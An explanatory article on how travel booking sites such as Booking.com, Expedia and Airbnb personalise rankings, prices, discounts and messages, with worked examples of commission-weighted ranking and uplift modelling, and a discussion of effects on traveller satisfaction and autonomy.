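# Personalised recommendations and offers in travel: how they work and what they do to satisfaction and autonomy

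## What does a travel company tailor, and from what information?

Personalisation means that a company uses data about a customer to decide what to show, offer or tell them. Travel companies that do this include airlines, hotel chains and online travel agencies, which sell other firms' rooms and flights. Their main tool is the recommender system, software that picks and orders options for a user by predicting how the user will respond.

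Fortune (2026) describes Booking.com as the world's largest online travel agency. More information is public about it than about most of its rivals because the EU's Digital Markets Act requires its parent company, Booking Holdings, to publish a summary of an independently audited description of how it profiles customers.

### One trip, five places to tailor it

Ruth, an invented traveller, lives in Cork and wants four nights in Porto in late October with her husband and two children. She has used her account with a large booking site three times in two years, always for work.

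She types in "Porto" and her dates and, being in a hurry, leaves the number of children at zero. The site returns several hundred places to stay. The order of those results is something a company can tailor, and it probably touches more customers than any other kind of tailoring. Booking.com explains in *How we work* (2025) that its default order draws on how often people click on and book each property, and also on the user's own past behaviour unless she has opted out. By August 2026 its privacy statement described sorting by "travel style", which the company reads from browsing habits and past purchases, according to Too Long Didn't Read's *Privacyverklaring (Privacy Statement)* (2026), a comparison of successive versions of that document. Expedia's *How our sort order works* describes something similar: the site may pin hotels that a user has clicked on or booked before, or show others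 like them. Order matters because so much of the clicking happens near the top. Expedia Group tells hoteliers that the top ten positions on Expedia and Hotels.com get 62% of clicks. (Some of those hotels would do well anywhere on the page, since popularity helped to put them at the top, so 62% overstates what position does by itself.)

Travel companies also tailor discounts and upgrades. Beside some of the hotels, Ruth sees a discount for members of the site's loyalty scheme. Booking.com's scheme, Genius, has several tiers, and the company automatically assigns each customer a tier based on past travel. eDreams, another European agency, tells customers that new users may see a one-time promotional rate and that subscribers to its Prime plan get exclusive prices.

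Travel companies can also tailor prices. Travel prices constantly change with demand, time and the number of seats or rooms left. This is dynamic pricing, and every buyer sees the same price at a given moment. Under personalised pricing, two buyers see different prices because of data about them. Booking.com's *Privacy Notice for Travelers* (2025) had a passage on "the pricing applicable to you", which said that prices could depend on the customer's region, among other factors, and that the company used the customer's IP address, device type and the site they came from for this purpose. The passage was gone by 20 August 2026, according to Too Long Didn't Read. Both versions are weak evidence of what the company does, because a price that varies by region may simply be an offer that a hotel makes to some countries, and a company can delete a passage without changing its practices.

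Two days after Ruth leaves the site without booking, an email invites her to finish the reservation. This is behavioural targeting, which means choosing adverts, messages or offers for a person based on records of what they have done. Booking.com's *Privacy Notice for Travelers* covers such reminders, along with messages about insurance that a customer left out of a booking, invitations to write a review, and promotions based on past reservations and behaviour tracked through cookies. The tailoring continues after Ruth gets home from Porto, when the site starts to suggest where she might go next.

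She could also have skipped the search form and asked a chatbot. In May, Booking Holdings' travel search site Kayak launched an assistant that lets people plan in a chat while flight, hotel and car results update alongside (Kayak, 2026). Booking.com followed in September with Lola, an AI agent that can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants (Dent, 2026). A company could tailor which hotels such an assistant mentions and how it describes them.

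These five differ in the options they leave Ruth. If the site puts the flat she would have liked best at position 40, she can still scroll down to it. If it shows her a higher price than it shows her neighbour, scrolling does not help, and she is unlikely to find out because she cannot see her neighbour's screen. A chatbot that names three hotels falls in between, because she can still book the others but has to look for them herself.

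### The data, and what a company infers from it

The kinds of data below come from the profiling summaries of Booking Holdings (2024, 2025) and from the privacy notice of December 2025. In Ruth's case, they might suggest the following.

| Kind of data | What the company records | What it might suggest about Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Search details | Destination, dates, number of adults, children and rooms | A couple's autumn city break |
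| Clicks | Pages she opens, times of her visits | She likes flats with a kitchen |
| Device and route in | Phone or laptop, language, the site she came from | She came from a price-comparison site, so she is watching the cost |
| Location | Rough position from the IP address, exact position if she allows tracking | She will need a flight |
| Past bookings and payments | Places, dates, length of stay, refunds, discounts | A business traveller who wants one bed near the station |
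| Loyalty status | Her activity in the loyalty scheme | She will probably come back |
| Correspondence | Emails and chats with customer service and with hotels | She once arrived after midnight |

The search suggests a couple and the history suggests a business traveller, but both are wrong. A company can also use inferred traits. *Learning to Match*, by Mavridis, Estevez and Bernardi (2018), describes a model that their employer, Booking.com, built for a very similar case. It estimates how likely it is that a user is shopping for a family trip. Many parents forget to enter their children and learn late in the process that the place they picked has no room for them, so the site uses the estimate to remind likely families early on to include their children.

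Other traits are harder to measure. The same researchers describe a model of how flexible a user is about dates. No customer record has a field for flexibility, so a team has to choose a measurable substitute, such as the number of different dates a user looks at, whether she books dates other than the ones she started with, or her answer to a survey question. Each choice produces a different model, and a customer labelled "flexible" is one who scores high on the chosen measure. Some choices also introduce bias. For example, a model trained only on people who booked may be a poor fit for visitors who never do.

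Some inferences serve the company's planning more than the customer's trip. Booking Holdings reported in 2024 that it inferred a consumer's "expected future value" from past reservations and used it in determining loyalty status and personalising marketing. The 2025 summary describes a similar category more softly, as the consumer's potential for future loyalty.

Chatbots give travel companies more detail about what customers want, most of which a search form has no box for. In a promotional account of its work with Booking.com, OpenAI quotes a Booking.com manager who noticed that customers had moved from typing a place name to typing requests such as a quiet beach in September with their dog.

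### Why travel is a hard case

A film service may see its customer several evenings a week. A booking site sees Ruth a few times a year. Engineers call a user "cold" when a system has too little data to predict what she wants, and the usual assumption is that she will warm up as she clicks. *Beyond Movie Recommendations* (2016), a study of Booking.com, explains why the assumption fails there: many users are active only rarely through the year, and they cool down again between trips, especially if they travel for different purposes. Mavridis and colleagues go further and say that a user's distant history is usually irrelevant, because most people travel only once or twice a year and their tastes may have changed by the next trip. (Booking.com nevertheless keeps a profile for up to ten years after the last account activity. Fraud checks may account for some of that.)

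Search queries do not fill the gap, since a typical one contains only a city and perhaps dates and the number of people. Because travel is expensive, people also compare offers across many websites, so each site has data on only part of the search. *Session-Based Hotel Recommendations* (2019) notes that this lack of information is worst for metasearch sites, which compare other sites' offers, often without requiring an account, and do not handle the booking.

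So a site has to rely on what Ruth does in the current session and on what similar people did before her. Booking.com's *How we work* gives a simple example of using similar people. If one customer often books Paris, Barcelona and Rome, and another often books those three plus Berlin and Madrid, the system may predict that the first would like Berlin and Madrid too. That is a reasonable guess for someone who likes city breaks, but Ruth's record consists of three work trips, so the system would compare her with the wrong people.

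A bad recommendation also hurts the customer more in travel than elsewhere. Ruth can switch off a bad film after ten minutes and return most things she buys online. She cannot inspect the room in Porto before she pays for it, and she first sees it when she arrives with two tired children. Whether she can cancel, and how much she gets back, depends on the hotel's policy. Good rooms also run out, which pushes her to decide before she has finished looking. Mavridis and colleagues list the lack of an "undo" among the reasons hotel recommendation needs its own methods.

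Rare purchases also make it hard for customers to learn whether a company's suggestions are good. A person who buys groceries from the same app every week may notice when its suggestions get worse or more expensive. Ruth has only one or two holidays a year to judge from, each in a different city, and she never finds out what the other hotel would have been like.

### Who pays the agency

Most booking sites charge travellers little or nothing directly, and hotels pay them a commission, which is a share of the booking's price. Booking.com collects its commission after the stay. If it has handled the traveller's payment, it instead keeps the difference between what the traveller paid and what it owes the hotel. According to the company's *Annual Report for the year ended 31 December 2025* (2026), bookings with payment handling brought in almost two thirds of its €19 billion turnover. Advertising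 and other income grew by 71% that year but still made up less than 1% of turnover.

Booking Holdings' *Notice of Annual Stockholders' Meeting and Proxy Statement* (2026) reports that customers booked $186.1 billion of travel through the group's brands in 2025, and that the group's revenue was $26.9 billion, or about 14% of that amount. This percentage is only a rough guide to the average commission, because the revenue includes adverts, insurance and payment fees.

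This arrangement often gives the agency good reason to please Ruth. If she cancels, it generally loses its commission, and if she hates the hotel she may not return. Returning customers are worth a lot. Travellers in the upper two Genius tiers made up just over 30% of Booking.com's active customers in 2025 but accounted for more than half of its room nights.

A booking site's interests can differ from a traveller's in smaller, more ordinary choices. Suppose two hotels in Porto would each cost Ruth €600, and one pays the site 15% commission and the other 18%. The site earns €90 from the first and €108 from the second. Showing her the second does her no harm if she would like both equally, but the site has the same €18 incentive to show it if she would slightly prefer the first. It also has an incentive to show her more expensive hotels at the same commission rate, and it earns nothing if she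 stays with a cousin.

Booking.com lists commission as one influence on its ranking, says that members of its Preferred Partner programme pay a higher rate, and puts an "Ad" badge on positions that hotels have paid for. Expedia states that it may place a hotel that pays more above one with a similar offer that pays less, but that it does not do this for flights. Neither company publishes how much weight commission gets. MoneySavingExpert (2019), a British consumer site, checked the default rankings of 14 hotel booking sites and found that eight took commercial factors into account.

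### Four things that can move separately

To find out whether its reminder to enter children works, the site can run a randomised experiment, or A/B test, which compares the behaviour of randomly chosen groups shown different versions. Among the likely families, it would randomly choose who sees the reminder and who doesn't. With large enough groups, a clear difference in behaviour can be attributed to the reminder. Simply comparing people who saw the reminder with people who did not would be misleading, because the site showed it to likely families, who differ from other people to begin with.

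A new model can slow the page down, which may put people off, so Mavridis and colleagues describe a test with three groups. The first group sees the old site. For the second, the computers run the new model but the page stays the same, so comparing the first two groups gives the effect of the delay. The third group sees the changed page, and comparing it with the second gives the effect of the change itself.

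An experiment like this gives a trustworthy answer about whatever the company chose to count, and the easiest thing to count is usually conversion, the share of visitors who book. Satisfaction is how pleased the traveller is with her choice and, later, with the trip. Booking.com says in *How we work* that clicks and bookings "directly reflect" a property's appeal and how satisfied its guests tend to be. That seems too quick, because Ruth clicks on a photograph and books from a description weeks before she sees the room. Booking.com also subtracts cancellations, which removes some regretted bookings, but only those where she changed her mind before the stay. Review scores are a closer measure of satisfaction, but they cover only the guests who write reviews, and a guest can give a hotel 9 out of 10 without knowing that a better one was further down the page.

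Bookings and customer satisfaction can move in opposite directions. A message that only one room is left might get a traveller to book a place tonight that she would have rejected in the morning. Booking.com has also built a model of price trends that can steer customers away from some dates and towards others. A customer who takes that advice and waits may be better off and happier, but that day she counts as a visitor who did not book.

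Autonomy is different from satisfaction. It means choosing by one's own considered aims, with knowledge of the relevant options and facts. A traveller could have a lovely time in a hotel she picked from a list that hid a cheaper, equally nice one. She would be satisfied, but the choice would have been less her own than she supposes. People who choose freely and with full information also sometimes choose badly and have a miserable holiday.

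Perceived autonomy is the feeling of being in control of a choice. eDreams tells its users "You are always in control", giving as its reason that they can sort and filter the results as they like. A user who sorts by price does take over most of the ordering. But eDreams also states on the same help page that agreements with partners may influence the placement of similar offers. A user who has never read this can feel entirely in control of a list whose order partly reflects those agreements. People can also have autonomy without feeling in control, for example when they have every relevant fact about 400 hotels and feel lost.

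A survey can measure the feeling by asking about it, but autonomy is harder to measure. To find out whether Ruth chose according to her own aims, a researcher would have to ask her what she wanted before she saw the list, show her afterwards what she had missed, and see whether she still made the same choice.

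## How does a booking site decide which hotel or flight to show first?

Ruth's search for Porto matches several hundred places to stay, and the site has a fraction of a second to put them in order. Published descriptions of booking sites list much the same steps. The site gathers candidates, predicts how likely this user is to book each one, combines that prediction with the company's other aims, and sorts the list. It then records what the user does and later uses those records to retrain the prediction model. The most detailed recent descriptions come from engineers at Airbnb, the home-rental site, who are describing their own employer's product.

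### Getting from millions of homes to one page

Airbnb has more than 8 million active listings, too many to score for every search, so it starts by choosing an area. It can't rely on the place name alone, because people who search for Cancún often book in Playa del Carmen, further along the coast. *High Precision Audience Expansion via Extreme Classification in a Two-Sided Marketplace* (2026), which covers this step, reports that 14.7% of the results users see for "San Francisco" are in places that earlier searchers for San Francisco had not booked.

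On Airbnb, a popular area can contain around a hundred thousand available homes. *Applying Embedding-Based Retrieval to Airbnb Search* (Abdool, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes how three models narrow them down, each handling roughly a tenth as many homes as the one before. The first, a fast model, turns the search and each home into lists of numbers and keeps the homes whose numbers are closest to the search's. To save time, the site computes the homes' numbers once a day, so this model uses the previous day's prices and availability, which the site updates later in the process. A slower, more accurate model then scores the remaining homes, and a third compares the highest-scoring ones with each other. In *Beyond Pairwise Learning-To-Rank At Airbnb*, Haldar, Zha and colleagues (2025) chose 60 homes for that final comparison because, beyond some point, extra homes added delay but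 hardly any accuracy.

A guest will not see a home that the quick model drops, however far she scrolls, unless she changes her search. Hotel sites trim their lists too. Expedia reserves the right to show only some of the available options in destinations with many.

### Predicting what Ruth will book

Airbnb's first ranking was a formula that staff wrote by hand. Replacing it with a model that learned from data gave one of the largest jumps in bookings in the company's history, according to *Applying Deep Learning To Airbnb Search* (2018). The models that Haldar and colleagues describe learn from pairs. From a year of search logs, the engineers extract a home that a guest booked and one that she did not book. The model gives each home a score, and a standard formula turns the gap between the scores into a probability:

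chance that the guest prefers X to Y = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of Y − score of X))

Suppose a flat by the river scores 2.0 for Ruth and a flat near the airport scores 1.2. The gap of 0.8 gives a 69% chance that she prefers the river flat. Training changes the model a little if she booked the river flat and more if she booked the airport flat. After many such corrections, the homes people tend to book when making similar searches have higher scores, and the site can sort by score.

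Airbnb once tested how well its model could predict bookings. The model and the company's own ranking engineers had to pick which of two homes a searcher had booked. The model was right 88% of the time and the engineers 70%, according to *Learning to Rank for Maps at Airbnb* (2024).

Haldar and colleagues use two identical flats in one building, one of them $10 cheaper, to show a flaw in scoring homes one at a time. Almost everyone would take the cheaper flat, so its score should be much higher than the other's. But compared with a very different home across town, the two flats should do about equally well, so their scores should be nearly the same. No single set of scores can meet both requirements, so the last model looks at the leading homes together. The more homes it could reorder, the more varied the prices on the first page became.

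### Guessing what kind of trip it is

All this depends on knowing something about Ruth, but the site has a record of only three work trips. Booking.com's answer, published in 2018, was to build many models that each estimate one thing about the current trip. One, by Mavridis and colleagues, estimates whether a traveller's dates are flexible. If Ruth scores as flexible, the site may suggest other dates. Otherwise it leaves out those suggestions, which would only distract her, and might show price trends for the dates she chose. Another model uses the booking patterns of different kinds of traveller to find hotels that suit families.

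Some of these models work without any clicks from the visitor, and they mostly affect what the site highlights. Once the visitor starts scrolling and clicking, other models use that behaviour to change the order of the results. *How we work* (2025) doesn't say which of these models Booking.com still uses.

Airbnb's method from the same period extracts more information from the clicks. Grbovic and Cheng described it in the 2018 paper *Real-time Personalization using Embeddings for Search Ranking*. They adapted the idea from software that learns which words are related by which words occur near each other in sentences. They used sessions instead of sentences, where a session is the series of listings that one user clicks with no gap of more than 30 minutes.

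Each listing gets a row of 32 numbers, called an embedding. Training moves two listings' embeddings closer together if users click on them near each other in a session, and moves them away from the embeddings of listings picked at random. The engineers made two changes to suit travel. They treated the home a guest finally books as a neighbour of every listing she clicked in that session, because a booking is a better sign of what she wanted than a click. They also drew some of the random listings from the same city as the clicked listing, since otherwise the model would mostly learn to tell cities apart. Best Practice AI, which summarises company case studies, puts the training data at more than 800 million sessions covering 4.5 million listings.

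The method does not require information about who Ruth is. If she clicks on two flats near the river, the site can move up other flats whose numbers are close to theirs and move down flats that resemble the ones she skipped. A new listing has no clicks, so Airbnb gave it the average of the numbers for the three nearest listings of the same type within ten miles. *A Simple Deep Personalized Recommendation System* (2019) solves the same problem for holiday rentals by estimating which destinations people would be searching for when they consider the new listing, then averaging the numbers for those destinations.

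To learn users' longer-term tastes, Airbnb had to use bookings, and most users had made five or fewer. So it grouped users into types by traits such as how often they book, what they spend per night and how many people they book for. This helps when a traveller's habits are steady, but Ruth would be grouped with people who occasionally book a single room, which would not help in choosing a flat for four.

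Airbnb has since moved to a single model, described in *JourneyFormer* (Zha, Xu and colleagues, 2026), that processes a guest's history in order. The model takes in up to 80 of the rarer events from the past seven years, such as bookings, cancellations, reviews and customer service tickets, and up to 200 listing views from the past 21 days. From these it computes 32 numbers, which the site stores and combines with the guest's next search. The model uses fewer than 100 raw inputs, down from around 900 measurements in the previous system, many of which were hand-made averages and counts.

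In a three-week A/B test, the new model raised the number of guests who made a booking and kept it by 0.55%, and nights booked by 0.82%. Airbnb regards even 0.3% as a very significant gain after years of refinement. A version with only the seven-year history raised the number of bookers by 0.31%. So Mavridis and colleagues were probably too pessimistic when they called a traveller's distant history usually irrelevant, at least for a company that can train on hundreds of millions of guest histories. In tests on past data, recent views improved accuracy more than the long history did. The model predicted best for guests with 11 to 20 recent views and did worse for those with more, perhaps because people who browse that much have not yet decided to travel.

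None of these ranking models is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, although Airbnb's new one uses the same basic network design, the Transformer. Size and speed are both obstacles to using a language model for ranking. Haldar and colleagues found that their ranking models got worse beyond 2 to 4 million adjustable numbers, because bigger ones fitted the quirks of the training data, and even a small language model has billions. A ranking also typically has to be ready in about a tenth of a second.

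Language models can help with tasks around the ranking. *Large Language Models in the Travel Domain* (Di Meglio, Somma and colleagues, 2025) tested two of them on cleaning up accommodation data for the reservation platform CaleidoHotels. The better one scored 99.6% for completeness. That matters to Ruth because a site can't match her to a flat with a cot if the record leaves out the cot. Airbnb is also exploring a "generative recommender", according to *Personalizing Airbnb search by learning from the guest journey* (Zha, Tan and colleagues), which gives no details. A language model that chose hotels directly would have its own biases, including one towards whichever hotel came first in its input, as *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) found.

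### Adding what the company wants

Booking sites rarely score listings only on the predicted chance of a booking. Airbnb also wants guests to enjoy their stay, so when training a new ranking model, Haldar and colleagues gave each booking a weight of 1 plus an amount based on the home's reviews. In an A/B test against the existing system, the new model raised uncancelled bookings by 0.61%, the value of those bookings by 1.20%, and the average trip rating by only 0.03%. *Predicting Potential Customer Support Needs and Optimizing Search Ranking* (2025) covers another aim, avoiding stays that are likely to end in a call to customer support.

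Airbnb also ranks the filters it suggests, such as "pool" or "wifi". *SIFT* (2026) scores each filter by multiplying the chance that the guest will use it by the chance that she will book if she does. A filter that nearly everyone uses but that seldom leads to a booking can therefore rank below one that fewer people use.

Commission can enter a ranking by the same kind of arithmetic. Booking sites do not publish their formulas, so the following rule is only an illustration. Suppose hotel A has a 0.10 chance of being Ruth's choice and would pay the site €15 in commission, while hotel B has a 0.08 chance and would pay €28. Multiplying chance by commission gives the expected commission, which is €1.50 for A and €2.24 for B. A is ahead on booking chance and B on expected commission. To combine the two measures, the site divides each by its highest value in the list, so that both run up to 1,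 and gives commission a weight w between 0 and 1:

score = (1 − w) × (booking chance ÷ highest booking chance) + w × (expected commission ÷ highest expected commission)

| Weight on commission (w) | Score of A | Score of B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | A |
| 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.84 | A |
| 0.4 | 0.87 | 0.88 | B |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.00 | B |

B overtakes A at a weight of about 0.38. Even at a weight of 1, when the site ranks hotels only by money, the chance of a booking still matters, because a hotel that nobody books pays no commission. The site therefore has no reason to fill the top of the page with terrible hotels, but it does have an incentive to favour the better-paying hotel among those Ruth might plausibly book.

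She sees the order but not the weight w. If B is at the top, it may be because the site predicts that she would like it best, or because it pays the site more. She couldn't easily find out by comparing lists, either. Suppose the weight is 0.4 and an expensive hotel C joins the list, with a 0.05 chance of a booking and €80 in commission. Its expected commission of €4 becomes the new maximum, which lowers the commission part of A's and B's scores. A now scores 0.75, B 0.704 and C 0.70. A is back on top, although A, B and the weight haven't changed.

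### What the companies disclose

Booking.com's hotel ranking takes account of clicks, bookings, commission and the Preferred Partner programme, as well as Genius membership and how quickly a property usually pays its commission. For US properties and US customers, it also considers whether Booking.com handles the payment. The company says that favouring Genius properties makes sense for customers because membership suggests a commitment to service. That may be true, but how promptly a hotel pays its commission doesn't help a traveller judge the room.

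The commission a hotel pays has long affected its position. Fáilte Ireland's *Booking com Research Summary*, which the Irish tourism authority produced in about 2014, says that properties paid at least 15% and could raise the rate in their account settings to rank higher. Expedia's Accelerator similarly lets a hotel temporarily pay more to gain visibility among similar hotels. Expedia also compares a hotel's prices on its site with those on other sites, so a hotel that offers a lower price elsewhere may drop down the page. This can steer travellers away from a bad deal, but it doesn't show them where to find the lower price.

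Booking.com is most open about profit in car hire, where it lists "profit" as a ranking factor alongside size and car specifications. It may also move a car up the list and label it "Featured", and one reason it gives is to help meet its obligations to suppliers.

Flights are easier to compare than hotels, and the published rules for ranking them are simpler. Booking.com's default order favours flights that do well on price, travel time, number of stops and baggage allowance, though an offer exclusive to Genius members may also rank higher. momondo, a travel search site, describes its default as the best trade-off between price and convenience. How much each factor counts is still a judgement. Booking.com says it may put more weight on total travel time than on stops if that suits its travellers, but a parent with two small children might well prefer a longer trip with fewer stops.

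If a traveller sorts hotels by price, Booking.com uses its own ranking factors only to break ties. If she keeps the default order, she has to rely on the lists of ranking factors that sites publish to understand it. Sites publish these lists partly because EU law requires them to explain their rankings. Booking.com says the importance of each factor can change with the property and with how people use the site, so it may not have one fixed set of weights to publish.

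### How past rankings shape the next one

After Ruth's visit, the site has a record of what she saw, clicked and booked. *MERIT* (2025), a paper on hotel ranking at Fliggy, Alibaba's travel site, describes how sites usually use clicks and orders to update their ranking models. But people's clicks depend partly on where the site places each option in the list.

Suppose two Porto hotels are equally attractive, and one in twenty people who look at either one clicks on it. The site happens to list one second, where 800 of every 1,000 visitors look at it, and the other thirtieth, where 100 do. The hotel in second place gets 40 clicks and the other gets 5. A model that learns from clicks per search will rate the higher-placed hotel eight times as attractive and keep it near the top, where it will get more clicks, even if nobody at the company intends this. Booking.com's main measures can have the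 same problem, because clicks and bookings both depend on being seen. Fliggy's model includes an index of each hotel's competitiveness, which is based partly on total sales and past conversion rate.

Popularity is some evidence of quality, since good hotels tend to get booked. The feedback loop between bookings and ranking is weaker for a single home than for a large hotel. An Airbnb flat disappears from the results for any night that is already booked, so other flats can take the top spot, while a hotel with 300 rooms can stay there for months.

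If the site knows how likely people are to look at each position, it can correct for this by dividing a hotel's clicks by that probability. In the example, 40 divided by 0.8 and 5 divided by 0.1 both give 50. Mavridis and colleagues list this method, inverse propensity weighting, among their remedies for biased data, but they warn that its guarantees depend on very strong assumptions and that estimating the probabilities takes at least one extra model. Another remedy is to place unknown hotels higher for a while, as Expedia may do with new properties, to find out whether people like them. Bykau and Zou (2024), in *Learning and Applying Airbnb Listing Embeddings in Two-Sided Marketplace*, corrected their training data for how often each listing appeared in it, because popular listings would otherwise have dominated. Their model is used in tools for hosts, but it learns from the same kind of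 guest behaviour.

The logs can also make a new model look better than it is. Airbnb tried updating its guest histories in real time instead of once a day, and accuracy on past data improved by more than 5%, but bookings did not improve. Zha and colleagues explain that the model had learned to keep showing guests the homes they had already looked at. Guests often book one of those, so the model looked accurate, but they didn't need to see those homes again.

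Another problem is that the logs generally cover only what the site showed. Abdool and colleagues found that their older training data left out every search that didn't show the home the guest eventually booked, so most of the examples came from the last 30% of a guest's search, when she had nearly made up her mind. They got better results by grouping all of a guest's searches for the same trip, including the early ones. For testing, they also began logging a small random sample of available homes that the guest never saw. This shows whether a model can pick out the booked home from a larger set, but not whether the guest would have preferred one of the unseen homes, because the test counts those as homes she did not choose.

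## How do models choose who gets an offer or a message, and does it work?

When Ruth leaves the booking site without choosing a place in Porto, the company can email her a reminder, add a discount to the email, or leave her alone. Discounts cost money and messages can irritate people, so the company has to decide which of the people who leave should get them.

The site's ranking model already predicts how likely each visitor is to book, and it is tempting to send the discounts to the people with the highest scores. But many of those people would book at full price, so a discount would only reduce what the company earns from them. The company needs to estimate how much the offer itself would change each person's behaviour. This change is the uplift:

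uplift = chance of booking with the offer − chance of booking without it

Drawing on their work at Uber, Zhao and Harinen (2019) point out in *Uplift Modeling for Multiple Treatments with Cost Optimization* that a customer can be very likely to buy and still have an uplift close to zero. In the tutorial *Uplift Modeling*, Moraes, Proença and colleagues (2023) at Booking.com call people who would buy anyway "voluntary buyers" and people who buy only because of the offer "persuadables".

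### Three customers and a €10 discount

Suppose a site earns €40 from a booking and pays €10 for a discount only if the customer uses it. The booking chances in this example are invented.

| Customer | Chance without discount | Chance with discount | Uplift | Expected earnings without | Expected earnings with | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 0.60 | 0.61 | +0.01 | €24.00 | €18.30 | −€5.70 |
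| Wavering | 0.20 | 0.35 | +0.15 | €8.00 | €10.50 | +€2.50 |
| Annoyed | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.03 | €12.00 | €8.10 | −€3.90 |

A booking is worth €40 to the site, or €30 after a €10 discount. The expected gain from offering the discount is the chance of a booking with it times €30, minus the chance without it times €40. Out of 100 loyal customers, 60 book without the discount and 61 book with it, so the site spends €610 on discounts to gain one extra booking. Out of 100 wavering customers, the discount brings 15 extra bookings worth €600 and costs €350. Annoyed customers book less often when they get the offer, perhaps because it interrupts them or makes them suspect that something is wrong with the hotel.

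So only the wavering customer should get the discount. A company that gave discounts to the customers most likely to book would start with the loyal ones and reach the wavering ones last.

A discounted booking earns three quarters of a normal one, so the offer has to raise a customer's chance of booking by at least a third to pay for itself. If it raised the wavering customer's chance from 0.20 to only 0.25, the site would gain bookings but lose 50 cents per customer.

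Loyalty schemes such as Booking.com's Genius seem to do the opposite, since they give discounts to people who already book often. That can still make sense if the discounts keep regular customers from trying a rival next year, a benefit that a calculation based on a single booking leaves out. Either way, two people can pay different amounts for the same room because of what the company knows about them, which raises ethical and legal questions.

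### Estimating an effect that nobody can observe

Ruth either gets the discount or doesn't, so the company never sees what she would have done otherwise. It can only estimate her uplift from how similar customers behave, and for that it needs a randomised experiment. If it gives the offer to 1,000 randomly chosen wavering customers and 350 book, while 200 of another 1,000 book without the offer, the estimated uplift for that kind of customer is 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15.

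Real sites have too many kinds of customer to compare by hand. The simplest automated method is to train one model on people who got the offer and another on people who did not. The first model predicts a new visitor's chance of booking with the offer, and the second predicts their chance without it. The site subtracts the second prediction from the first to estimate the offer's effect on that visitor.

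An offer's effect is usually small compared with the errors in estimating it. Suppose 20 people in 1,000 normally book and the offer raises this to 23. Chance alone often moves the gap between two groups of that size by six or seven bookings, so a trial with 1,000 people in each group could easily miss the effect or get its direction wrong. Each of the two models also makes its own errors, which don't cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the other. In Zhao and Harinen's comparisons, the two-model method did not do particularly well in many scenarios. They extend an alternative, the X-learner, which starts with the same two models but uses them to estimate what each person would have done in the other group. For someone who got the offer, it takes her actual result (1 if she booked, 0 if she didn't) and subtracts her predicted chance of booking without the offer. For someone who didn't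 get the offer, it subtracts her actual result from her predicted chance of booking with it. It then trains further models to predict these differences directly.

Most visits to a booking site come from people who do not intend to buy that day, and many come from automated programs that copy pages. To avoid much of the noise from these visits, Booking.com researchers Goldenberg, Albert and colleagues (2020), in *Free Lunch! Retrospective Uplift Modeling for Dynamic Promotions Recommendation within ROI Constraints*, used only visits that ended in a booking. If a trial gives the offer to a random half of visitors, the share of bookers of a given type who had the offer shows its effect on that type.

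In the example, 100 wavering customers would make 35 bookings with the discount and another 100 would make 20 without it, so 64% of the 55 bookings would come with the discount. The share is just over 50% for loyal customers (61 of 121) and 47% for annoyed ones (27 of 57). A share above 50% means that the discount raises bookings. The €10 discount pays for itself only if it produces at least four bookings for every three made without it, which is a share of 57%, and only the wavering customers are above that. The site can therefore train a single model to predict this share. This calculation assumes that every booking earns and costs the same, but the researchers also give a longer version that drops this assumption.

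### Making the money go round

Booking.com's researchers aimed to win as many extra bookings as possible without the campaign as a whole losing money, so the profit from some customers could pay for offers to others. A company that cared only about profit would limit its offers to wavering customers.

A fourth invented type, the hesitant customer, has a 0.30 chance of booking without the discount and a 0.38 chance with it. The uplift is 0.08, and the site can expect to lose 60 cents on each offer. The €2.50 it gains from one wavering customer would cover the loss on four hesitant customers, who would bring 0.32 extra bookings. The same €2.50 would cover less than half the loss on one loyal customer and bring about 0.004 extra bookings.

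Choosing who gets an offer on a limited budget is a version of the knapsack problem, in which someone packing a bag with a weight limit wants the most valuable set of objects that fits. A quick method that works well is to pack the objects in order of value per kilo until the bag is full. Here the value is the extra bookings and the weight is the money the offer loses. The site first gives the offer to everyone for whom it wins bookings and makes money. It then gives it to people for whom it wins bookings at a loss, in order of extra bookings per euro lost, until the money runs out. In practice, visitors arrive one at a time, so the site sets a cut-off score from past data and checks each new visitor against it.

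*E-Commerce Promotions Personalization via Online Multiple-Choice Knapsack with Uplift Modeling* (Albert and Goldenberg, 2021) covers the case where a site has several discounts but can give each customer only one. The site then has to compare the extra bookings from each increase in the discount with the extra cost. Suppose the wavering customer's chance of booking would be 0.31 with €5 off, 0.35 with €10 off and 0.37 with €15 off, giving the site expected gains of €2.85, €2.50 and €1.25. Going from €5 to €10 adds 0.04 of a booking and costs 35 cents, or about 0.11 bookings per euro. Going from €10 to €15 adds 0.02 and costs €1.25, or 0.016 per euro. The hesitant customer's €10 discount adds 0.13 bookings per euro, so if money is short, the site should fund it before raising the wavering customer's discount above €5.

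### What happened when Booking.com tried it

Goldenberg and colleagues began with an ordinary A/B test on Booking.com's website that lasted several weeks. Everyone in one group could get a free benefit if they booked a place to stay, and the other group got no offer. (The paper uses a free lunch as its example but does not name the real benefit.) The offer clearly raised bookings, but the extra revenue did not cover its cost, so on those results the company would have had to drop it.

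The researchers trained four kinds of model on the records of this test, more than 100 million visits, and compared the models on past data. The two-model method found no group of customers for whom the offer would break even. The method that uses only data from bookers did best. By its estimate, giving the offer to 31.4% of customers would capture 79.7% of the extra bookings from giving it to everyone, at no net cost.

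They then tested this method in a second live trial with four randomly chosen groups. The return is the extra revenue minus the extra promotion cost, divided by that cost, so a return of 0.36 means each extra euro spent on the promotion brought in €1.36 of extra revenue.

| Group | Who got the offer | Return | Extra bookings, as a share of those from offering it to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nobody | – | – |
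| B | Everyone | Below 0 | 100% |
| C | Customers above a fixed cut-off | 0.36 | 66% |
| D | Customers above a cut-off that the researchers regularly updated | 0.24 | 74% on average, 80% in the last period |

Choosing which customers got the offer turned a loss into a gain. The evidence for this is good because the test was live and customers were randomly assigned to the four groups. The fixed cut-off captured 66% of the possible effect, compared with the 80% predicted from past data, so results based only on past data should be treated with caution. The cut-off also seems to have been too strict, because the campaign had money left over. Updating it extended the offer to 47% of customers, and the return was still well above zero. The paper gives the extra bookings only as a share of group B's, so we can't tell whether the free benefit raised bookings by a tenth of a per cent or by ten per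 cent.

Albert and Goldenberg's study also started with a live trial lasting several weeks. Customers got one of three levels of discount on Booking.com products, or none. All three discounts raised purchases but lost money, and those that raised purchases more lost more. The researchers then took 200,000 customers from the data, predicted how each discount would affect each of them, and compared ways of handing out the discounts with a budget of zero.

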